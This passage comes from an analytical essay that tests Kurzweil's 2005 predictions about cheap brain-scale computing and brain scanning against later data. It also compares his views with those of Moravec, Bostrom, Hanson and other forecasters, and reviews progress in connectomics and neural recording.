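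|---|---|---|---|
| Computing "today", from Honigmann | Not stated | 4.8 × 10¹³ | About 210 |
| Computing in 2023, from the 11,200-fold gain in Kurzweil | Not stated | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | About 75 |
| Average AI chip, end of 2025, from Epoch AI | 16-bit | 8.8 × 10¹³ | About 115 |
| Average AI chip, end of 2025, from Epoch AI | 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | About 57 |
| Google TPU v6e, end of 2025, from Epoch AI | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | About 22 |

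Even these figures make the forecast look more accurate than it was. Epoch uses the speed on the chip's specification sheet, which real programs rarely reach, and leaves out the price of the server around it. For the TPU, it uses what Google pays to have the chip made, which is probably well below what an outside buyer would pay. The best chip was still 22 times short at the end of 2025, the latest of Kurzweil's three dates.

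Epoch AI found that computing performance per dollar had doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, while its earlier analysis of machine-learning chips gave 2.1 years. At the faster rate, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second between about 2033 and 2036, more than a decade after the 2020 date Kurzweil used. Epoch's averages are not strictly comparable with his chart, which follows the best machine available at each time, but the difference is too small to make the 2020 date correct.

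### Did Kurzweil lower the target?

The shortfall nearly disappears if a brain needs less computing power than Kurzweil thought in 2005. According to the reader's review, the 2024 book uses 10¹⁴ cps, a hundredth of the earlier figure. *Halfway to the Singularity* says in a footnote that he "consistently" uses 10¹⁶, but it cites pages from the 2005 book for that figure. The review is probably right, because the reviewer had just read the new book and describes Kurzweil's fallback argument that if 10¹⁴ proved too low, enough computing power would be available soon afterwards.

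A target of 10¹⁴ is defensible, since Kurzweil got that figure from both the retina and the hearing model before he added his margin. By that standard, $1,000 bought a brain's worth of computing in 2023. By Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵, the TPU v6e still had only about half the necessary computing power at the end of 2025. But the 2005 forecast set the target at roughly 10¹⁶, and adopting a lower one nineteen years later doesn't change the fact that the forecast missed. The lower target does suggest that the miss may matter less for AI than a factor of 75 implies.

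### Buying more chips

Companies that build AI can afford a brain's worth of computing before its price falls to $1,000. At the average price at the end of 2025, 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second cost about $57,000 in chips. Even the uploading figure of 10¹⁹ cost about $57 million, well within the budget of a large technology company.

Spending on AI chips rose much faster than the computing power each dollar bought. Epoch's quarterly figures add up to about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, nearly sixteen times as much. Over the same period, computing power per dollar increased only by a factor of about 2.5. The chips sold in that last quarter could together perform about 10²² 8-bit operations per second, a million times Kurzweil's figure for one brain.

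AI developers also have a reason to buy far more computing capacity than one brain has. A machine with the brain's capacity that learned at a person's pace would need twenty years to reach the level of a twenty-year-old. Doing the same amount of computing in 100 days would take 73 times the capacity. Kurzweil knew that an artificial brain would have to learn, but his threshold of 10¹⁶ cps covers running a brain and leaves out the extra capacity needed to train one quickly.

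The rise in spending fits his theory, because the equations in his appendix include exponential growth in the resources devoted to computing. It also makes the $1,000 threshold less important for the 2029 date. Kurzweil had always expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ cps in the early 2010s, long before personal computers, and the first human-level machine could run in a data centre. Missing the $1,000 target matters more for his 2045 date, which he calculated by multiplying the computing that $1,000 buys by the amount the world spends.

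## Who else in the 2000s expected the brain to be the route?

Kurzweil took one of his estimates of the brain's computing power from Hans Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist, but Moravec did not expect brain research to supply the software. Several other forecasters gave the brain a large part in their predictions, but they used it in different ways. Some used it to estimate how much computing an intelligent machine would need. Some used it as a source of principles, such as learning rules, that engineers could put into their own software. Others treated it as an object to copy, whether or not anyone understood why it worked. Kurzweil did the first two and expected copying to come later.

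### Moravec's robots

In the early 1970s, Moravec was trying to get a computer to see in three dimensions and found the computer far too slow. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec disagreed and began estimating how fast a computer would have to be to match a brain.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his forecasts had changed since the 1970s. In 1974 he estimated that a brain performs a trillion operations per second, and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years by wiring a million chips together. By the end of the decade he expected it to take about twenty years. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he raised the estimate to 10 trillion operations per second and expected a $10,000 computer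 to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In *Robot* (1998), he raised it again to 100 trillion, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2030.

His estimate of the brain's computing power grew a hundredfold over those years, while the amount he expected anyone to spend on matching it fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000. The smaller budget accounts for much more of the delay. His later dates are for when the hardware would cost $1,000, so a developer with a large budget could have it much sooner.

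Moravec treated hardware dates as a guide to when intelligent machines would arrive. At the start of *Power and Presence*, a chapter of *Robot*, Moravec (1998) described their arrival as "paced by the growth of computing power". Moravec (1998) gave his reasons in the paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, where he argued that AI had made little progress between 1960 and 1990 because its researchers were stuck with computers that ran about a million instructions per second. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful over that period, but AI groups kept buying cheaper ones. When their machines got faster in the 1990s, programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars long distances.

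This history supports the claim that slow computers held AI back. It is weaker evidence that faster computers alone would be enough, because researchers also had thirty years to improve their methods, and Moravec does not separate the two effects.

For the software, Moravec (1995), in *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, considered imitating nervous systems directly but called this approach "very slow", partly because examining working brains is tedious. He allowed that new instruments might change that. Conventional AI had captured some rational thought, which he guessed was only about a millionth of the problem. He instead backed robotics, where engineers would give machines a few abilities at a time, in roughly the order animals evolved them, occasionally looking to biology for hints.

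He expected four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade:

- In the 2000s, robots with the computing power of a reptile would move around and handle objects, but follow fixed programs.
- In the 2010s, robots would learn from reward and punishment.
- In the 2020s, they would practise tasks in a simulated world before trying them.
- In the 2030s, they would reason, using programs that the AI industry had developed separately, and have the general competence of people.

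Moravec used the brain mainly to estimate how much computing power a human-level machine would need. He and Kurzweil expected such machines at about the same time, but Moravec thought robots would master walking and grasping long before they could hold a conversation, and that they could be built before anyone had finished reverse-engineering the brain.

By 1998 Moravec was putting more weight on learning. He pointed out that programs for reading printed text had relied on hand-built feature detectors in the late 1980s, but that the best ones had since come to learn everything from examples. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to process large sets of training data. The manufacturer would then copy the results into every robot. Developers make language models in much the same way, training a network once in a data centre and then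 running many copies. But Moravec was thinking of robots that people would train under careful supervision, and he did not propose training a machine to predict text.

### Principles from the cortex

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, came much closer to Kurzweil's route several years before *The Singularity Is Near*. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he set out a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of this century. He first used the brain to estimate the computing power required. Moravec's method gave him a lower estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a count of signals between neurons gave him an upper estimate of 10¹⁷. He expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

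For the software, Bostrom wanted a method that needed little human input. He saw little promise in Cyc, a database of facts and rules of thumb that a team had been entering by hand for over a decade. He thought a machine that imitated the brain could learn as a child does if it had fast hardware, the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure and plenty of sensory input. Cameras and microphones could already supply the input. He also thought that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that neuroscientists were not far from knowing them.

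The initial structure worried him more. If every mental ability depended on its own intricate inborn circuit, researchers would have to work out a huge number of circuits. Bostrom thought the evidence pointed the other way:

- In newborn ferrets whose visual signals experimenters had redirected to the auditory cortex, that region became sensitive to visual features.
- People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille.
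- When an injury destroys part of the cortex early in life, other areas can often take over its work.
- The wiring of the cortex looks remarkably similar from one region to another, and even between species.

He concluded that the cortex starts out as a fairly general learning device and gets most of its specialised organisation from experience. Researchers might therefore need only a limited amount of neuroscience. The ferret experiments show that one patch of cortex can learn another's job, but they don't show the rule it learns by, which engineers would need.

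Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that in about fifteen years, by 2012, neuroscientists would know enough to put the brain's basic principles into a computer. This would not require a complete understanding of the brain or a realistic model of it. His reasons, which resembled Kurzweil's, were that the field had come a long way in the previous fifteen years and that better instruments were on the way. In a March 2008 postscript, he reported no major breakthrough in general AI and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent. He said he had meant to outline the case for an early date, without denying that there was a case against it.

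Bostrom also gave two reasons for doubting backpropagation. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but "it doesn't scale well", because training time rose steeply with size. It also needed a detailed error signal for every output, and he could not see where that would come from outside narrow tasks. Both worries were sensible in 1998, but developers now use backpropagation to train language models with billions of connections. The error signal comes from the text, by comparing the network's prediction with the actual next word. Bostrom expected the brain to be the route partly because he thought backpropagation would not scale, and its later success removes that reason.

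Jeff Hawkins, the engineer behind the PalmPilot handheld computer, drew even more heavily on the brain for principles. In *On Intelligence* (2004), he argued that the whole neocortex runs one general procedure, which stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next. He wanted engineers to build machines that use this procedure, and thought AI researchers had gone wrong by paying so little attention to the brain. But he did not want to reproduce a human being, with human emotions and drives. He also rejected the Turing test as a measure of intelligence, so a machine could prove him right without passing the test Kurzweil used for his 2029 forecast.

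### Copying without understanding

Moravec also described how a machine might copy a brain. In *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon opens the skull of an anaesthetised patient and rests a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain. According to *Pattern Identity*, an essay on uploading, the instruments scan the first few millimetres while magnetic resonance measurements build a three-dimensional chemical map. This was a way to move an existing mind into a machine, and his dates for intelligent robots did not depend on it.

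Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research and later became an economist, thought that people might copy a brain into software before they could design human-level AI. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he considered the possibility that designing intelligence is among the hardest tasks engineers will ever face. If so, computers as powerful as a brain would arrive well before anyone knew how to program them to be intelligent. Meanwhile, researchers might learn how small parts of the brain, such as cells or synapses, respond to one another. They could then take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every part, and run the whole brain as software.

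Hanson compared uploading a brain to "porting" a program, or moving it to a different kind of computer. A programmer can do that without understanding the program, as long as he understands the language it is written in. The upload would have human-level intelligence even if its makers understood the brain only at the lowest levels.

This reverses the order Kurzweil expected. Hanson called his scenario "rather likely" but gave no date, and he argued only briefly that uploading would come first. He spent most of the essay on the economic effects if it did. Because people could copy an upload as easily as any other software, he expected the number of workers to explode and wages to fall.

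Hanson took part in a workshop in Oxford in May 2007 that led to a much more technical treatment, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). It listed the technologies that emulating a brain would require, from scanning and image processing to simulated neurons and a simulated body. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished knowing how each part of the brain responds to signals from knowing why the parts are arranged as they are. An emulation needs the first kind of knowledge for every relevant part, but they saw "little need for whole-system understanding".

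Kurzweil objected that someone who copies the brain without understanding it cannot know which details to keep. The roadmap offers a partial answer, since an engineer might find out what matters in a single neuron by experimenting on neurons, without a theory of thought. Sandberg and Bostrom still called the choice of relevant properties "a crucial issue" and described their work as a first draft. They also thought that emulation had the advantage of being a well-defined research goal, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. That is a reason to study emulation, but it does not imply that emulation will come first.

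By 2008, Bostrom had used the brain in all three ways. His 1998 paper treated it as a measure and a source of principles, and the 2008 roadmap treated it as an object to copy. He was also following attempts to simulate brain tissue in detail, such as Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project. Counting all three uses as support for "the brain route" would put Bostrom, Hanson and Moravec in one group, although they disagreed about what engineers would have to understand.

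### Other routes

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023. He listed four ways it might happen: computers might become intelligent themselves, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become superhuman through very close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which the first three depended, and did not rely on brain research.

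A forecast that lists several routes is more robust, because it can still come true if one of them fails. It is also harder to learn from, because if superhuman intelligence had arrived by 2023, almost any method of achieving it would have fitted Vinge's list.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", worked on systems called Novamente and later OpenCog. They combined logical reasoning, evolutionary learning and other methods in one architecture, and were based more on a theory of how a mind is organised than on a map of the brain. Goertzel also helped to survey 21 people at a 2009 conference on general AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that respondents typically gave 2040 as the year by which a machine would have an even chance of passing the Turing test, and 2045 for research worthy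 of a Nobel Prize. Their typical date for the Turing test was more than a decade later than Kurzweil's, even though the group was committed to building general AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He thought designers should work out how intelligence functions and build it deliberately, and he criticised the hope of creating it by copying neurons without understanding how they work. Like Kurzweil, he saw a need to understand intelligence, but he did not expect that understanding to come mainly from brain scans.

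Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, began with mathematics but also took an interest in neuroscience. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and studied an idealised agent that no real computer could run. In 2011, his forecast for human-level AI had a mean of 2028, one year before Kurzweil's date.

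### What AI researchers expected

These writers were unusual in publishing long arguments about human-level AI. Two polls give a broader picture of opinion, though neither used a representative sample.

The first poll took place in 2006, the year after Kurzweil's book came out, at a Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI. The audience included many prominent researchers and graduate students. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results from the organisers. One question asked when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 89 voters, 25 (28 percent) chose an answer within 25 years. Just over half chose a hundred years or more, or never.

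On a separate question, only 9 of 123 voters, or 7 percent, expected machines to be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence within 25 years. The two questions had different numbers of voters, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people who shared Kurzweil's optimism about understanding the brain did not expect a human-level machine to follow within a few years.

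Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two Oxford conferences on general AI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited living authors in the field. They received 170 responses from 549 invitations, or 31 percent. Response rates ranged from 10 percent for the Greek association to 65 percent for the general-AI conferences.

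They asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents could tick as many as they liked.

| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms drawn from neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Architectures combining several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
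| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with bodies | 34.9% |
| Methods nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

Algorithms from neuroscience, the option closest to Kurzweil's route, tied for second place with 42 percent, so the idea was clearly mainstream. But the percentages for all seventeen options add up to about 474, which means the average respondent chose between four and five. Those who chose neuroscience thought it might be among the largest contributors, a much weaker claim than Kurzweil's, and 58 percent left it out even though they could choose as many options as they wanted.

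Among respondents from the general-AI conferences, 46 percent chose whole brain emulation, compared with none of the most-cited authors. The conference respondents made up about two-thirds of those who chose it. Müller and Bostrom found no other significant differences between the groups, but with only 29 replies from the most-cited authors, they could have missed quite large ones.

The sample probably overrepresented people who took human-level AI seriously. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the missing respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to be sure.

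The respondents' median estimate for an even chance of such a machine was 2040. The researchers found no relevant correlation between the approach people chose and the date they gave. Those who favoured neuroscience therefore did not give noticeably earlier dates than the rest, as they might have if they had shared Kurzweil's belief that brain research was about to deliver the software.

Language modelling was not on the list, so the results don't show how many respondents expected it to matter. The nearest options were neural networks and large-scale datasets. At most 35.5 percent could have ticked both, and ticking both did not amount to predicting that a network trained on text would acquire general abilities. Moravec, Bostrom and Hanson did not propose training a network on text in their 1990s papers either. Marcus Hutter, Legg's thesis supervisor, came close. In 2006 he launched a prize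 for compressing a large sample of Wikipedia. A program compresses text well by predicting it well, and Hutter thought that compressing it better and better would require something like intelligence.

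## Did brain scanning improve on the predicted schedule?

Brain scanning is far better than it was in 2005, but every kind that researchers have tracked improved more slowly than the yearly doubling Kurzweil predicted. The shortfall is largest for scanners that work from outside the skull and smaller for microscopes used on exposed or dead tissue. The nanobots he expected to do the finest scanning don't exist.

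### What yearly doubling implied

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of non-invasive scanners, which work from outside the skull, was "doubling about every twelve months (per unit volume)". Later in the same chapter, he claimed that both resolution and speed were improving at a similar pace for every kind of scanning, including microscopes that image the brain through an opening in a living animal's skull and machines that destroy dead tissue as they scan it. He trusted these trends as much as the falling price of computing. Kurzweil (2006) said that he could give a figure for the resolution of brain scanning in 2014 that was "likely to be correct".

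A scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, the three-dimensional version of pixels, and measures one value for each. Doubling the resolution per unit volume halves the volume of each voxel. Halving its width takes three doublings, because a cube half as wide has an eighth of the volume. By Kurzweil's account, the most common technique for watching the brain at work in 2005 had voxels one to three millimetres wide. Starting from one millimetre, nine yearly doublings give a width of an eighth of a millimetre in 2014. Twenty doublings make the volume about a million times smaller and give a width of about 10 micrometres in 2025, roughly the size of a cell.

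Tracing a circuit requires seeing the connections between cells, which are much smaller than the cells. Resolving one micrometre would take another ten doublings, until 2035, and many synapses are smaller than that. Even if scanners outside the skull had kept to Kurzweil's schedule, they would not have shown individual connections by 2029, which is why his forecast relied on nanobots.

### Scanning from outside the skull

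MRI uses a strong magnet and radio waves to make images, mostly of the water in tissue. Functional MRI (fMRI) repeats the scan every second or so to detect changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons.

In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley described a new 7-tesla scanner that routinely does fMRI in cubes 0.35 to 0.45 millimetres wide. The next year the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, published the first images of living human brains from an 11.7-tesla scanner. These showed anatomy rather than activity, at a resolution of about 0.2 by 0.2 by 1 millimetre.

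A cube 0.4 millimetres wide has about a sixteenth of the volume of a one-millimetre cube, which amounts to four doublings in eighteen years. On Kurzweil's schedule, fMRI would have reached that resolution in 2009. The French voxels have about a twenty-fifth of the volume of a one-millimetre cube, which is between four and five doublings. Starting from three millimetres, the coarse end of the 2005 range, raises the fMRI gain to about 420-fold, or nearly nine doublings, but that compares an ordinary scanner then with one of the finest now. Halving the width again would add only three doublings, so a somewhat better record would still leave fMRI well behind Kurzweil's schedule.

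MRI resolution is hard to improve because smaller voxels contain less water. A voxel half as wide gives an eighth of the signal. Averaging several scans reduces the noise, but only in proportion to the square root of their number, so making up for an eightfold loss takes 64 times as long. Stronger magnets and better receivers recover part of the signal, but they are very expensive, and each new magnet takes years to build.

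fMRI also measures blood flow, which Kurzweil acknowledged in 2005 is only an indirect guide to what synapses are doing. Finer voxels would not solve this problem. Human cortex has very roughly 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, judging by the sample described below, so a voxel 0.4 millimetres wide averages over about a thousand of them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives non-invasive methods little space because they cannot pick out individual neurons or their single pulses, called spikes.

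### Recording from living neurons

Researchers have to open the skull to record individual neurons. Microscopes used this way could already show very fine detail in 2005. Kurzweil noted in a Q&A about the book that new tools could show individual connections and "watch them fire in real time". These scanners lacked coverage, so the number of neurons they can follow at once is a fairer test of progress than their resolution.

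The older method uses electrodes, which pick up the change in voltage when a nearby neuron fires. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. They expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within fifteen years. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, judges that their prediction largely came true. Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles that carry a thousand or more electrodes, now routinely record from hundreds of neurons, and several probes together can record from thousands.

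Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter, partly because progress sped up and partly because analysts fitted the data differently. Stevenson revised his figure to six years. A neuroscience blog post, xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), got 4.5 years from a model that gives more weight to the largest recordings, which are mostly recent. A second model, which let the growth rate rise, gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years. Stevenson then redid the analysis and got 4.5 to 5.6 years.

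In the newer, optical method, researchers genetically modify an animal so that its neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when the cell fires and calcium floods in, and they film the glow through a microscope. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates from data since 1990 that the doubling time is 1.6 years for imaging and 5.2 years for electrodes. The largest recordings have reached about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, a little over 1 percent of the neurons in the animal's brain.

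| Measure | Doubling time | Gain over 20 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's forecast for all scanning | 1 year | 1,000,000-fold |
| Neurons followed by optical imaging, from *NeuroAI for AI Safety* | 1.6 years | 5,800-fold |
| Neurons followed by electrodes, from *NeuroAI for AI Safety* | 5.2 years | 14-fold |
| Neurons followed by electrodes, from Stevenson and Kording | 7.4 years | 6.5-fold |
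| Voxels per unit volume in human fMRI, 2005 to 2023 | 4.5 years | 22-fold |

Optical imaging came closest to the forecast, with a gain of several thousandfold in twenty years, but that figure is also the hardest to interpret. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) cautions that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have multiplied, because a slow film of a million cells contains different kinds of information from a fast voltage recording of a thousand.

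Zanichelli and colleagues try to correct for this by multiplying the number of neurons by how often the instrument samples each one, up to 200 times a second. By that measure, the rate at which researchers can record data from living brains has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. If it had doubled every year for those 17 years, it would have risen by a factor of about 130,000.

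Recording in humans has benefited least from these gains. The optical methods can't be used in humans because they require genetic modification, so researchers rely on electrodes, usually in patients who already need brain surgery. In one set of operations that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, surgical teams recorded up to about 100 neurons at once from a single Neuropixels probe, for 10 to 20 minutes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Reaching that number from 100 would take about 30 doublings, or about 150 years at 5.2 years per doubling.

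### Why fineness, speed and coverage compete

A two-photon microscope, a standard tool for filming cells in a living brain, moves a laser's focus from point to point and must collect enough light at each one to show whether the cell is glowing. The more neurons it covers, the less often it can return to each one. The million-neuron recording in mice sampled each cell only twice a second, while some neurons fire dozens of times a second. The calcium signal also rises and fades more slowly than the voltage, so spikes that come close together blur into one.

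Other proteins glow in direct response to voltage and can show single spikes, but they need a very fast camera, and each short exposure catches little light. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a state-of-the-art 2024 experiment that followed just over 300 neurons in mouse cortex at 400 frames a second for more than 20 minutes. That is fewer neurons and a lower frame rate than Kurzweil predicted in 2005 for a camera under development at the University of Pennsylvania. The camera could already scan about 100 cells, and he wrote that a future version would follow up to 1,000 at more than 1,000 frames a second.

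Electrodes are fast enough, but each one detects only the neurons near it, and inserting more of them displaces brain tissue. Recording is also harder when the animal moves. Most of the largest recordings come from animals with their heads clamped in place, while a freely moving mouse can carry a microscope that weighs less than three grams and images around a thousand cells.

Researchers can record the largest share of the brain in small, transparent animals. They have filmed about 80 percent of the brain of a larval zebrafish, which has roughly 100,000 neurons, but at only a few frames a second. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, they have recorded about half of the nervous system. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) extrapolated the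 trends and concluded that recording every neuron in a mouse might take from two decades to a century.

Kurzweil's plan needed only the basic pattern of each brain region, and recording a million neurons might well be enough for a patch of cortex. But the million-neuron recordings come from mice. The slow progress in humans is more damaging to his forecast, because he was relying on human data to explain language and reasoning.

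### Mapping a dead brain

Most of these limits do not apply to dead tissue. It does not move, and researchers can spend months imaging a single piece under a microscope. They use dead tissue to make a connectome, a map of neurons and the connections between them.

Researchers first treat the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, then cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs every slice in enough detail to show single synapses. Software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice, and marks the synapses. It makes mistakes, usually by breaking one neuron into pieces or joining two together, which people then correct in a stage called proofreading.

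| Connectome | Year | Volume | Neurons | Synapses | How complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 1986 | Whole nervous system of an animal 1 mm long | 302 | About 5,000 | Complete |
| Adult fruit fly brain (FlyWire) | 2024 | About 0.04 mm³ | About 140,000 | Over 50 million | Complete and proofread |
| Mouse visual cortex (MICrONS) | 2025 | 1 mm³ | About 120,000 | 523 million | Small fraction of neurons proofread |
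| Human temporal cortex (H01) | 2024 | About 1 mm³ | About 16,000 | About 150 million | 104 neurons fully proofread |
| Whole human brain, for comparison | None | About 1.2 million mm³ | 86 billion | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion | Not attempted |

The fly brain map is a landmark because it is the first complete map of an adult brain that can control flight and courtship. Other groups have since proofread a map of the whole central nervous system of a male fly, which has about 166,000 neurons. The human sample, which a surgeon removed during an operation for epilepsy, is about 0.00007 percent of a brain, so a whole brain would equal more than a million such samples.

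In 2005 the only complete connectome was still the worm's, with 302 neurons. By 2024 the largest had 140,000, about 460 times as many, so the number had doubled roughly every two years. That is much faster than MRI improved. Yearly doubling would have reached about 160 million neurons by 2024, more than twice as many as a mouse has.

Proofreading improved fastest. Zanichelli and colleagues report that an early project to trace neurons in the fly brain took 11.2 hours of human work per neuron in 2018, and that FlyWire had cut this to 19 minutes by 2021. Neural networks that trace cells automatically accounted for most of the reduction, so AI was speeding up the brain research that Kurzweil's route relied on to improve AI.

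Scanning whole brains at a coarser scale has also sped up, though not as much as Kurzweil predicted. In 2005 he described a machine at Texas A&M University that could scan an entire mouse brain in a month at a resolution of 250 nanometres. In 2024 a team using a method that swells the tissue before imaging it scanned entire mouse brains in 24 hours per colour of label, at a slightly coarser resolution. That is thirty times faster, or about five doublings in nineteen years. Neither scan is fine enough to trace every connection.

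The electron microscopes used to map a connectome show where the synapses are but reveal little about the chemicals and receptors that help set each one's strength. They also can't record neurons firing, because the tissue is dead. MICrONS recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse before mapping the same piece of cortex, so researchers can compare the neurons' activity with their connections. Such matched data are still very rare, which limits the simulations that people can build from connectomes.

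### What a whole mouse would cost

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons in roughly 440 cubic millimetres, so MICrONS covered about 0.2 percent of it. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, for mapping the rest. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The total comes to roughly $100 to $300 per neuron.

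Zanichelli and colleagues think a five-year project to scan a mouse brain would need 40 to 50 microscopes rather than 20, each with 91 beams working in parallel. They estimate that the images would fill about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes, before compression. Even if the project were funded today, the scanning would finish after 2029. A human brain is around 3,000 times larger than a mouse's, and its images would fill 2,000 to 3,000 exabytes.

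Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that costs have fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm connectome, in today's money, to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall towards $1 by 2030. The previous hundredfold drop took nearly four decades, so another in about five years would depend on a change of method rather than a continuation of the trend.

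E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, expects PRISM, a method it developed, to cut the cost of a whole-brain connectome at least a hundredfold. PRISM makes neurons produce different combinations of 18 proteins, which work as a barcode. If the software loses track of a neuron, it can look for the same barcode further along without a person's help. In a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with barcodes than with a single colour. A whole mouse brain is more than 40,000 times larger than the test piece.

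For now, researchers aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain. The US National Institutes of Health started a $150 million programme in 2023 to develop the methods, but changes in its priorities in early 2025 appear to have disrupted funding for one of the main projects, a $33 million effort led by Harvard. Smooth exponential curves tend not to show such disruptions. Connectomics depends on a few grants and lacks the huge market that paid for each new generation of computer chips.

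### Nanobots

Kurzweil imagined billions of nanobots recording from inside the brain's capillaries and sending the data wirelessly to computers outside the body. He pointed out that almost every neuron lies within two or three cell-widths of a capillary, so robots in the bloodstream could get close to nearly all of them.

Kurzweil considered the blood-brain barrier, a tightly sealed lining that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain, the most serious difficulty. A robot small enough to slip through would be only 20 nanometres across, too small to do much. He suggested that a larger one might stay in the capillary and push a very thin arm through the wall, scan through the wall with light, or break out and repair the hole. These designs existed only on paper, and he based his date on the general trends towards cheaper computing and smaller machines. He called the date conservative.

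Nobody has built a robot the size of a blood cell that can record a neuron inside a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues' survey of recording methods has chapters on electrodes, ultrasound and light but none on nanobots. In a lecture published in 2007, Kurzweil said that existing nanobots were already "quite sophisticated" at therapeutic tasks, and reasoned that a billionfold gain in capability would take them into the brain by 2029. But a scanner must sense a neuron's activity and transmit what it finds, and a particle can treat a disease without doing either.

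The closest device in use to the brain-scanning nanobots Kurzweil predicted is an implant made by the company Neuralink, which is much larger and does not move through the brain. A surgical robot inserts 64 flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the patient's cortex. In one patient, some of the threads pulled out of place after surgery. The implant lets paralysed people control a computer, but it records from only one small area of the brain.

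The 2020s have about three years left, so Kurzweil's nanobot forecast is technically still open, but nanobots may already be too late to help produce human-level AI by 2029. If they appeared in 2029, researchers would only be starting to collect the data that he expected them to have understood by then.

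## Did brain data turn into working models of thought?

Scanners improved more slowly than Kurzweil expected, but neuroscientists have far more data than they had in 2005. His plan also required them to turn that data into models quickly. In chapter 4 of *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that the ability to build working simulations "follows closely upon the availability of the requisite tools and data". Elsewhere in the book, he claimed that researchers already had effective models of "several dozen regions of the human brain".

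Models have followed brain data quite closely for the early stages of hearing and for simple reflexes in flies, but not for the human cortex, which handles most reasoning and language. Nobody has used brain data to build a machine that can hold a conversation.

### What became of the 2005 models

Lloyd Watts turned his model of hearing into a commercial chip that removed background noise from mobile phone calls. He had studied the auditory pathway since 1989, when he joined the microelectronics pioneer Carver Mead at Caltech. His company, Audience, raised $45 million in venture funding and released the chip, its first, in 2008, according to MIT Technology Review's *Clear Calls* (2008).

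*Voice Processor based on the Human Hearing System*, a set of slides by Watts, Massie and colleagues (2008), describes a two-microphone chip that splits sound into frequencies with a transform modelled on the cochlea. The chip labels the pieces by pitch, direction and onset time, then groups those that seem to come from the same source, a process psychologists call auditory scene analysis. It then selects the speaker's voice and reverses the transform to turn it back into sound. Audience was the first company to deliver a chip based on auditory scene analysis, according to the Audio Engineering Society's notes on a talk by Watts (AES, 2008).

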